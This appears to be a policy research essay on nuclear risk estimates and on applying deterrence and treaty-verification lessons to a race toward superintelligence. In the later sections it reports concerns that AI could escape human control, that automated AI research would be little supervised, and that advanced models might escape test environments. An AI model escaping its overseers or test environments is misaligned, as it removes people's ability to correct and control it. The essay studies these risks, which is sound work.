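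In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons. They told about 750 people that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with a conventional or a nuclear strike. Both would kill about the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90 percent chance of success, 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was 70 percent, 39 percent preferred the nuclear one, and when it was 45 percent, about half did.

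If the taboo were unconditional, support for the nuclear strike would have stayed low whatever its odds of success. Many people who opposed it were mainly worried that it would set a precedent and lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That worry is about consequences, so it resembles deterrence more than a moral rule.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a survey scenario modelled on the American decision to drop the atomic bomb in 1945. Nearly 800 Americans read that Iran had attacked an American warship, that the United States had invaded, and that the invasion had stalled. The president could fight on and lose another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender. When a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred it to fighting on. When it would kill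 2 million, 48 percent still did. Support was 67 percent for conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000, so aversion to nuclear weapons as such lowered support by only about 11 percentage points.

These experiments are good evidence that public outrage would not reliably stop a president from ordering a nuclear strike on a country that cannot strike back. They are weaker evidence about how leaders would decide, because respondents had a few minutes, no advisers and no responsibility for the result, and most of them had to choose between two military options. The scenarios also deliberately left out retaliation, so they cannot show how much mutual assured destruction has contributed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945.

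### What officials did in war games

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972, in which American officials and officers acted out a government's response to an invented crisis. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the opponent had them.

The players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons against opponents without them fits Tannenwald's argument, but other motives could also produce it. Pauly considers five reasons for restraint: deterrence, doubt that the weapons would be useful, fear of setting a precedent, concern for reputation, and ethics. Any of the last four could explain this reluctance, and so could deterrence, if players feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate on its ally's behalf. The players also knew that nobody would die if they made the wrong choice.

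Other games have ended badly. Hellman lists Proud Prophet, an American game from 1983, and quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that a recent game had ended with "global nuclear war". Officials have a reason to mention games that serve as warnings, and most results are secret. Hellman wants the government to declassify more results because they could help analysts estimate how often a crisis or conventional war would turn nuclear.

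### The expert study of 2024

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 experts in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the study. Its main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts, 1 percent among the superforecasters and 10 percent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public.

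A 5 percent probability over 21 years amounts to about 0.24 percent a year, and a 1 percent probability to about 0.05 percent. Both rates are compatible with 81 years without nuclear use. The experts disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent. Participants with high forecasts often mentioned weakening arms control agreements, current conflicts and the spread of nuclear weapons. Those with low forecasts often cited mutual assured destruction.

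There is little basis for choosing between the groups. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within months. The experts know the subject better, but specialists may have overestimated related risks before. In a 2005 survey, 79 specialists gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that would happen four times out of five if the 20 percent estimate were correct.

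Williams and colleagues then asked how six policies would change the risk.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off or be launched by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
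| Joint rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the test-ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| An end to the American president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| A treaty to stop producing material for warheads | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked |

None of the six policies limits warheads or delivery vehicles. The production ban comes closest because it would make enlarging an arsenal harder, but it would not affect existing weapons. The finding that the six policies would halve the risk therefore provides evidence about the value of communication and safeguards, but almost none about caps on arsenals.

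The figure is also rough. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' median estimates for each would combine to a cut of about 65 percent, so the experts evidently thought the policies overlapped. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 36 percent, less than the 42 percent they estimated for all six together.

Supporters of the communications network often cited the Cuban missile crisis. Skeptics thought that China or North Korea might not answer, or that a state might use the network to mislead. One respondent agreed that the network would prevent some misunderstandings but thought that "most of the risk comes from countries deliberately choosing to act". If so, neither of the two most favoured policies would do much about the main risk.

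### What the respondents said about treaties

A smaller group of respondents considered a successor to New START with similar limits and inspections. The 25 experts whose answers counted gave a median estimate that the treaty would cut the risk by 20 percent, the same as for failsafe reviews. The median estimate among the 11 superforecasters was 5 percent. The median expert put the chance of such a treaty being agreed at 20 percent. A renewed ban on intermediate-range missiles was rated similarly for its effect but given only a 5 percent chance of being agreed.

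Respondents who valued a successor treaty said that it would keep Washington and Moscow talking, build confidence through inspections and prevent an uncontrolled arms race. Sceptics said that the permitted arsenals would still be large enough to cause a catastrophe, that a treaty would not stop a government from using its weapons in a war, and that the danger was greater between other countries. One wrote that "arms limits do not translate to risk reduction" but considered the accompanying monitoring a major guardrail.

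Williams and colleagues asked participants to count only the treaty's own effects and to ignore what its signing would reveal about relations. The answers give some reason to doubt that people can do this. The median expert lowered the forecast by 20 percent, the same as in the study's first survey, where an agreement could also count as a sign of better relations. If experts had counted that sign in the first survey and ignored it in the later question, the later reduction should have been smaller, though the two questions differed in wording and in who answered them.

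Respondents thought that wars mattered far more than arsenals. The median expert's forecast would triple if a conflict between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people, and more than double if China invaded Taiwan. It would rise by only a tenth if the number of nuclear warheads worldwide passed 15,000 by 2030, from about 12,000 now. It would rise by a similar amount if missile submarines became easier to detect, and the median superforecaster would not change the forecast at all. Theories of first-strike stability imply that easier detection of submarines would matter much more.

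Fifteen experts raised their forecasts by a median of 25 percent when they considered what would happen if the United States gave a larger role to weapons below 50 kilotons, a change similar to the one the Pentagon is reportedly drafting. Nine superforecasters saw no effect.

These smaller samples show little more than what a few informed people thought. Williams and colleagues warn against comparing them closely. They also acknowledge that few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and that the policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

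### Why estimates of escalation differ so much

The Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 to find out where such disagreements come from. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the organisers report that 36 people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop covered a possible conflict between the United States and one opponent: North Korea, Russia or China. Participants read four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that each would climb through five stages:

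- 100 more deaths
- a nuclear alert by the opponent
- nuclear use by the opponent in the region
- nuclear use by the United States
- a nuclear attack on an American state

For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by a factor of 10²⁰. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps, which magnifies disagreements about each one. Giving each step a 10 percent chance yields one in 100,000 overall, while giving each a 1 percent chance yields one in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

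Participants also disagreed about the order of events. Each person's estimates implied that a war reaching the last stage would probably have followed one particular path, with an average probability of 70 to 75 percent. But participants differed over which path was most likely, with at least five different answers for every crisis. In discussion, the same people stressed how hard it was to predict the course of events.

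Most of them agreed that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the opponent's first use and least likely to reach the United States. This was the view in about two-thirds of the answers. It is more optimistic than Paul Nitze's picture of an exchange that doubles at each step. The judgement matters for any strategy based on limited strikes, but it rests on no actual cases, since no war between two nuclear states has ever passed the first of these nuclear stages.

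The participants generally thought that, after an opponent had used a nuclear weapon, a wish to protect the nuclear taboo would have little influence on an American president's decision. They expected the credibility of American promises to allies to matter more. This is compatible with Tannenwald, who was explaining why nobody uses nuclear weapons first, but it suggests that, in the experts' view, the taboo would give little protection once somebody had broken it.

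The organisers calculated that making any of the last three steps slightly less likely would reduce the chance of an attack on an American state more than doing the same for an earlier step. Yet when they asked participants for a practical way to make those last steps less likely, many struggled to name one, and most proposals had little connection with the participants' own estimates. Participants at all three workshops mentioned hotlines. The organisers thought it would be more practical to focus on early nuclear alerts, since the estimates implied that 40 to 45 percent of alerts would come before 100 more people had died, and governments have real alerts to study.

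### Estimating risk from chains of events

Hellman arrives at his figure of about 1 percent a year by ruling out 10 percent and 0.1 percent. He considers 10 percent too high because deterrence had lasted 66 years when he wrote, counting from 1955. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it implies an average of about a thousand years before a nuclear war. If crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 come once in 66 years, about fifteen would occur in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably turn nuclear. That leaves 1 percent, to the nearest power of ten, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. For a child with a life expectancy of 85 years, that range implies a lifetime risk of between 25 and 92 percent.

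Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous each crisis is. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange in 1962 at one in 100. If Bundy was right, the chance of nuclear war in fifteen such crises is 14 percent, and the yearly risk is about 0.015 percent, far below that limit. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war was at least thirty times higher, and Hellman's method cannot show which man was closer. Hellman has become less confident in fixed ranges since his first paper on the subject in 2008, and now recommends asking experts for the full spread of probabilities.

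Breaking a disaster into steps may be more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the overall risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control* sketches a "fault tree" for hypersonic weapons that traces nuclear use back to error, miscalculation or intention. Miscalculation requires high tension, a false belief that an attack is coming, and a failure to correct that belief.

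Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year there is a 10 percent chance of high tension, a 5 percent chance that the tension leads to a false belief, and a 20 percent chance that nobody corrects the belief in time. The yearly chance of nuclear use through miscalculation is then 0.1 percent. A hotline that halved the chance of a false belief going uncorrected would cut this to 0.05 percent. But if deliberate use adds another 0.3 percent, the total falls only from 0.4 to 0.35 percent, or by an eighth. The value of a hotline therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from mistakes, and the experts disagreed about that. Limits on warheads would instead reduce the pressure on a government to use its weapons before it loses them.

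### Forecasts made before New START expired

Two forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, seem to offer a direct comparison of nuclear risk with and without the New START treaty or a successor. In late 2024, 15 forecasters on *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced by another similar treaty* gave a 3.6 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035. *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced* (2021) showed 4.8 percent from 25 forecasters.

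The gap of 1.2 percentage points does not measure the treaty's effect, because the forecasters' ranges overlapped and the two groups were small and may have included different people. The gap was also unstable. In September 2025 Metaculus still showed 4.8 percent for the case without a treaty, with 27 forecasters. In October the page for another Metaculus question, AlyssaStevens's *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty* (2022), listed both forecasts at 3 percent.

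Even a large and steady gap between forecasts with and without a treaty would prove little about the treaty's effect, because governments sign treaties when relations are good. Suppose that relations are equally likely to be good or bad, that the risk of war is 2 percent when they are good and 6 percent when they are bad, and that a treaty has no effect on that risk. If 80 percent of good relationships produce a treaty and only 20 percent of bad ones do, the risk is 2.8 percent in cases with a treaty and 5.2 percent in those without. Forecasters who estimated these risks correctly would report a gap of 2.4 percentage points, twice the one on Metaculus, even though the treaty had no effect.

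New START has expired since the 2024 expert forecast, which settles part of what the forecasters were uncertain about but should change their forecast very little. If an expert gave the median answers of 5 percent for the overall risk, 20 percent for the chance of a successor treaty and 4 percent for the risk with a successor, the implied risk without one is 5.25 percent, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5.25 = 5. Learning for certain that no successor was coming would therefore raise that expert's overall estimate by only a quarter of a percentage point. The expiry alone should raise it by less, since the two countries could still negotiate a treaty. This calculation combines medians from different groups, so it shows only the likely size of the change.

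Other commentators think the expiry matters more. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that the expiry makes the world less safe even without a new arms race, and calls it a negative signal. But the lapse may reveal relations that were already bad, in which case the danger had risen before February. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) pointed out that the two countries would be without binding limits, and without talks on new ones, for the first time since the early 1970s. Forecasters had little experience to draw on, because these conditions had never occurred while China had an arsenal like its present one.

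Some of the questions that Williams and colleagues asked will be settled in 2026 and others in 2030. Scoring the forecasts will show whether the experts or the superforecasters better predicted nearer events, including whether Washington and Moscow would reach another arms control agreement by 2030. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 percent chance that New START would be renewed until at least February 2027.

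## Deterrence as a model for dangerous AI

Forecasters who thought nuclear war unlikely often credited mutual assured destruction, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want a similar threat to restrain a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

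### What states would threaten

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a country that is falling behind in AI. If the leading country builds superintelligence and controls it, the AI could design weapons that nobody else can counter. If the leading country loses control of it, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten the survival of the country that is behind, so its government will not wait to see which one happens.

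In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. A country with a lead of a few months could pull far ahead once its research ran at machine speed. It would also be more likely to lose control of its AI systems, because people would supervise little of the work.

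The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An early step might be to corrupt a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. Starting with milder responses gives the rival a chance to back down.

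Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already close to this situation, whether or not anyone endorses it. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. To make the situation less dangerous, the paper recommends that governments tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them against attack, and gradually accept outside checks.

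The proposal therefore combines a prediction with a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the two are hard to tell apart, and a defender of the proposal replied that it could have been clearer. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. States might well sabotage each other's AI projects and still fail to reach a stable balance.

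### Where the parallel with MAD fails

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. The table covers the most important conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Answer from MAIM's defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat survives a first blow | Hidden forces can strike back after an attack | Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds | MAIM relies on pre-emption and needs no retaliation |
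| The trigger is visible | Sensors detect a missile launch within minutes | Research advances by degrees, often in secret | Fully automated AI research is a recognisable line |
| The attacker is known | A missile's path usually shows its origin | Cyber sabotage may be untraceable | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
| Both sides know the cost | Destroyed cities | A delay of unknown length | Even delay and the cost of protection slow a rival |

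Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison with MAD because they used it mainly as an illustration. They add that MAD has succeeded although reality never fully met its assumptions. Tracked submarines and false alarms during the Cold War support them on that point. But the difference between punishing an attack and preventing an AI project affects almost everything else about how the threat works.

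A government with a secure second strike can wait for an attack before responding, but one relying on MAIM must decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project without knowing how long it has. If it waits too long, the rival may be able to block any sabotage, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that would have failed or posed no threat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the value of winning, V, exceeds

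(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 1. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, it is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 112. If the enemy's forces are so secure that the chance is only 1 percent, the prize must be worth more than 99,100.

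In the model's AI race, a state that waits gets no such protection. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else, and if the leader's AI escapes control, the state that waited suffers too. Suppose π is now the chance that whoever builds the AI keeps control of it, and is 50 percent for either country. A state is then equally likely to suffer D whether it races or lets its rival race, so D drops out of the comparison and the prospect of catastrophe deters neither state. Racing is worthwhile whenever the prize exceeds I/π, which is 2, whereas the nuclear formula would give a threshold of 1,002.

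That result assumes that the rival will race no matter what the other state does. If threats could stop both states from racing, waiting would be safe again, which is what MAIM's proponents hope to achieve. Their case therefore depends on whether the threat of sabotage is frightening enough and whether a state can carry it out in time.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first published critique from RAND, pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. An invented example shows how hard this makes deterrence. A project costs 1 and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If sabotage stops nine such projects out of ten, trying is still worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, or five times the cost. Sabotage would have to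 work more than 98 percent of the time to make the project a bad bet. If it worked only 90 percent of the time, the saboteur would have to add a penalty worth more than 4, which means attacking something besides the project.

Abecassis describes this as the difference between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment. Denial is usually more stable, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny anyone superintelligence. Developers who find that a training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it, though Abecassis acknowledges that the sample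 is small. Cautious leaders might also give up a project with a favourable expected return, because they dislike a high chance of losing a huge investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that ignores it. Protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time away from research. If the threats focus on the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. A government that hardens its data centres and refuses all talks has revealed its intentions. These claims are reasonable, but they are about slowing a race, a more modest aim than deterring one.

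The threat may also be too dangerous to carry out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND group's view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders answer that only a few data centres matter for frontier AI. Wildeford and Delaney think the state facing sabotage could deter it. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

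Nuclear history offers evidence on both sides. India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan in 2025 without a nuclear reply, so a nuclear arsenal does not always prevent attacks on a country's territory. But great powers have tolerated very threatening advances by their rivals. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before its first test in 1949, and neither superpower attacked China's before 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, could not threaten American cities in return. The Soviet and Chinese cases are better precedents, and they suggest that leaders hold back, although none of those leaders believed that a rival was about to dominate the world permanently.

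Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not need attribution, since a developer who fears sabotage is deterred whoever might do it. Yet they expect a rival to learn from early, limited sabotage that it has crossed a line. A rival can hardly learn that from an unattributed attack, because a training run that fails for no obvious reason looks like a bug, and a government that cannot tell who sabotaged it cannot know whose demands to meet. Covert sabotage can cause delay, but a state that wants to send a message has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

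### Could a rival see a decisive advance in time?

Much of what outsiders can observe is hardware, since satellites can photograph data centres and governments can trace chip purchases. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on these signs and on watching what AI scientists do. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much as hardware and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

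The DeepSeek case is good evidence that a government can miss a rival's progress even when the rival wants to publish it. It is weaker evidence that a government could miss a decisive advance, because R1 narrowed a gap and did not give China a commanding lead. Thousands of AIs doing research around the clock would also presumably need far more computing power than R1 did.

An observer can make two kinds of mistake, and Arnold thinks either could be disastrous. Washington might see China buying advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage its AI projects. Or it might miss a new model design and lose the race without knowing that it was almost over.

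False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to a decisive advance in any year, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of such cases but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other years. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm would then be 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false. American officers checked their radars in 1979 and 1980, but an agency that suspects a secret algorithm has no second source to check. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier than it was for those officers, because the rival may be using the time to win.

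The most important disagreement is over how much time rivals would have to respond. Abecassis thinks a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks expects it to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable", and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. If a recursion takes six months and a rival's agencies need three months to be confident of what they see, three months remain for warnings and sabotage, but a recursion that takes three weeks leaves no time for either. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

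Mazarr makes the opposite objection to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with scientific discoveries and manufactured goods taking years to follow. No single step would therefore be worth a war. Abecassis describes a related problem, "salami slicing", in which a state advances so gradually that its rivals can never justify responding to any one step. MAIM therefore works best when AI progresses at a moderate speed, fast enough to frighten other governments into acting and slow enough for them to see what is happening.

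Even someone inside the project would find the trigger hard to define. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training by giving it tools. A reply to Wildeford and Delaney in defence of the paper draws the line at using thousands of AIs to do fully automated research. That is easier to define than a level of ability, but it may be harder to detect from outside, because the same data centre could run customers' chatbots one month and automated research the next.

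Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the country's power grid. The example shows that a state can be vague about how it would respond to an event that everybody would notice, but under MAIM the event that would prompt a response may be hidden.

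Inspections could help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect it. It could threaten other targets until the rival opened its data centres, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary espionage can support the first threats, with inspections following later. Arnold warns that spies who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it. Each government would therefore have good reason to tighten security and spread false reports that it was behind. A defender of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper welcomes theft as a way of closing the gap between rivals, but the state whose research was stolen would probably object.

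The same defender accepted that poor visibility and uncertain sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought both problems manageable for now because there are few large data centres and their security is weak. That seems a fair judgement about whether a rival can find the main projects, but a less convincing one about whether it can tell how close they are to success.

### Should data centres stay vulnerable?

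Both sides in the dispute over whether to protect AI projects appeal to the Cold War. MAD left cities exposed but needed weapons that could survive an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat data centres like cities and want them to stay open to attack so that nobody dares to race. Their RAND critics treat them more like missiles, because a data centre that is valuable and easy to destroy gives an opponent a reason to strike first, as vulnerable silos do.

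Mazarr says that MAIM inverts MAD by making first strikes the means of enforcement. In 2025 the RAND group warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the United States and China promising not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development, and disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out a crisis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an older proposal that states threaten to retaliate against attacks on their essential AI infrastructure, the kind of attack MAIM depends on.

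These alternatives do little about the danger that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors. Protecting data centres lowers the risk that a rival will attack them, but it also lets the owner pursue superintelligence undisturbed, and a pledge of restraint does not stop an AI from escaping control. Mazarr's plan is safer if progress is gradual and the builders keep control, while MAIM looks better if one project could suddenly overtake or endanger everyone, as long as others could see it coming.

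Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Other states could monitor those more easily and would have more time to respond. But governments would have to forgo advanced AI and its benefits.

### What governments have done

No government has publicly adopted MAIM or said that it would sabotage a rival's data centres to prevent superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to carry out the strategy. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that Chinese experts do not expect China to face a great strategic disadvantage soon. The Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider spreading AI through the economy as important as having the best model.

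Chinese officials have since sounded more worried. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), the state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. These fears resemble the ones behind MAIM, but neither the minister nor the regulator threatened to sabotage American projects.

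Governments may be preparing such attacks in secret, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. Attacks prepared in secret could delay a rival's project, but they cannot deter a government that does not know about them. Meanwhile, the race could raise the risk of nuclear use in a more familiar way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The experts in the 2024 forecasting study were already worried about such a war.

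## Treaties and inspection as a model for dangerous AI

Governments that fear a rival's AI could instead agree on limits and let each other check compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a country may refuse to restrain its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are restraining theirs. Mutual sabotage also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, but under a treaty the rival has agreed to help with the monitoring. Several writers have studied nuclear history to learn how governments reach such agreements and how well inspectors can check compliance.

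### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about new technologies such as AI.

The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department had commissioned. The report, written mainly by a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspections alone could not keep a nuclear industry peaceful. It proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with a military use, while states kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that this version relied on openness and cooperation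 rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, changed it in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage and could back out before then. Williams (2005) quotes Baruch telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

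Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

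Each government had asked the other to give up its main protection first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that they would have failed even without this dispute, and that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The order of steps may be easier to settle for AI, because the United States and China both have advanced systems and could make concessions at the same time.

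The episode also shows that a radical proposal can become official policy within a year of a shock, in this case the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the dangers of a future technology may not be so visible before governments have to act, and that one case can prove little.

The plan also had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer's group expected to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but making such fuel turned out to be impossible. Proposals for AI that rely on tamper-proof chips run a similar risk, because chips that would stop a determined government do not yet exist.

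### The record of nuclear inspectors

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) takes a more encouraging view of later nuclear history. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, compared how governments have checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, although some weaker predecessors failed badly.

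The worst inspection failures came from checking only what states declared. No state has tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a plant that the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency missed. Iraq hid its programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and came close to making a bomb before its defeat in 1991 exposed the work. Negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would report secret plants, and that states would never accept inspectors with far-reaching access.

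After Iraq, the agency offered states an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors better access to undeclared sites. Baker found only one state, Iran, that appears to have pursued nuclear weapons under these rules, though Iran denies it.

Baker draws "qualified optimism" about AI from this record, but only for rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Governments would first have to find ways of inspecting chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and they would also need a modest inspection system that they could strengthen quickly. The nuclear record supports the recommendation to start modestly, since the strong inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

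The history of nuclear inspection also shows the danger of starting with weak rules. Inspectors got a second chance in Iraq only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Even under the stronger rules of the Additional Protocol, inspection is slow. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it was still evaluating whether secret nuclear work existed in 60 of the 132 states where both its standard agreement and the Protocol were in force. A government that thought a rival was months from superintelligence could not wait that long.

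### Why technology with many uses is hard to limit

States can agree to limit a technology more easily if outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use. Agreement is also easier if the technology is not widely used in the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors who examine a widely used technology will see many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

Warships are widely used but easy to tell from cargo ships, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspectors. Nuclear technology is less widely used, but its civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, though they learn little there about a country's other forces. States have accepted such visits for decades.

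Anti-satellite weapons were harder on both counts. In talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach satellites. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much, and no agreement followed.

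AI looks at least as difficult to control by treaty, since the same model can serve both an office and an army, and both increasingly depend on such models. States might therefore do better to restrict how they use AI than which AI they have. A ban on certain attacks, for example, needs no inspectors in data centres, but other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

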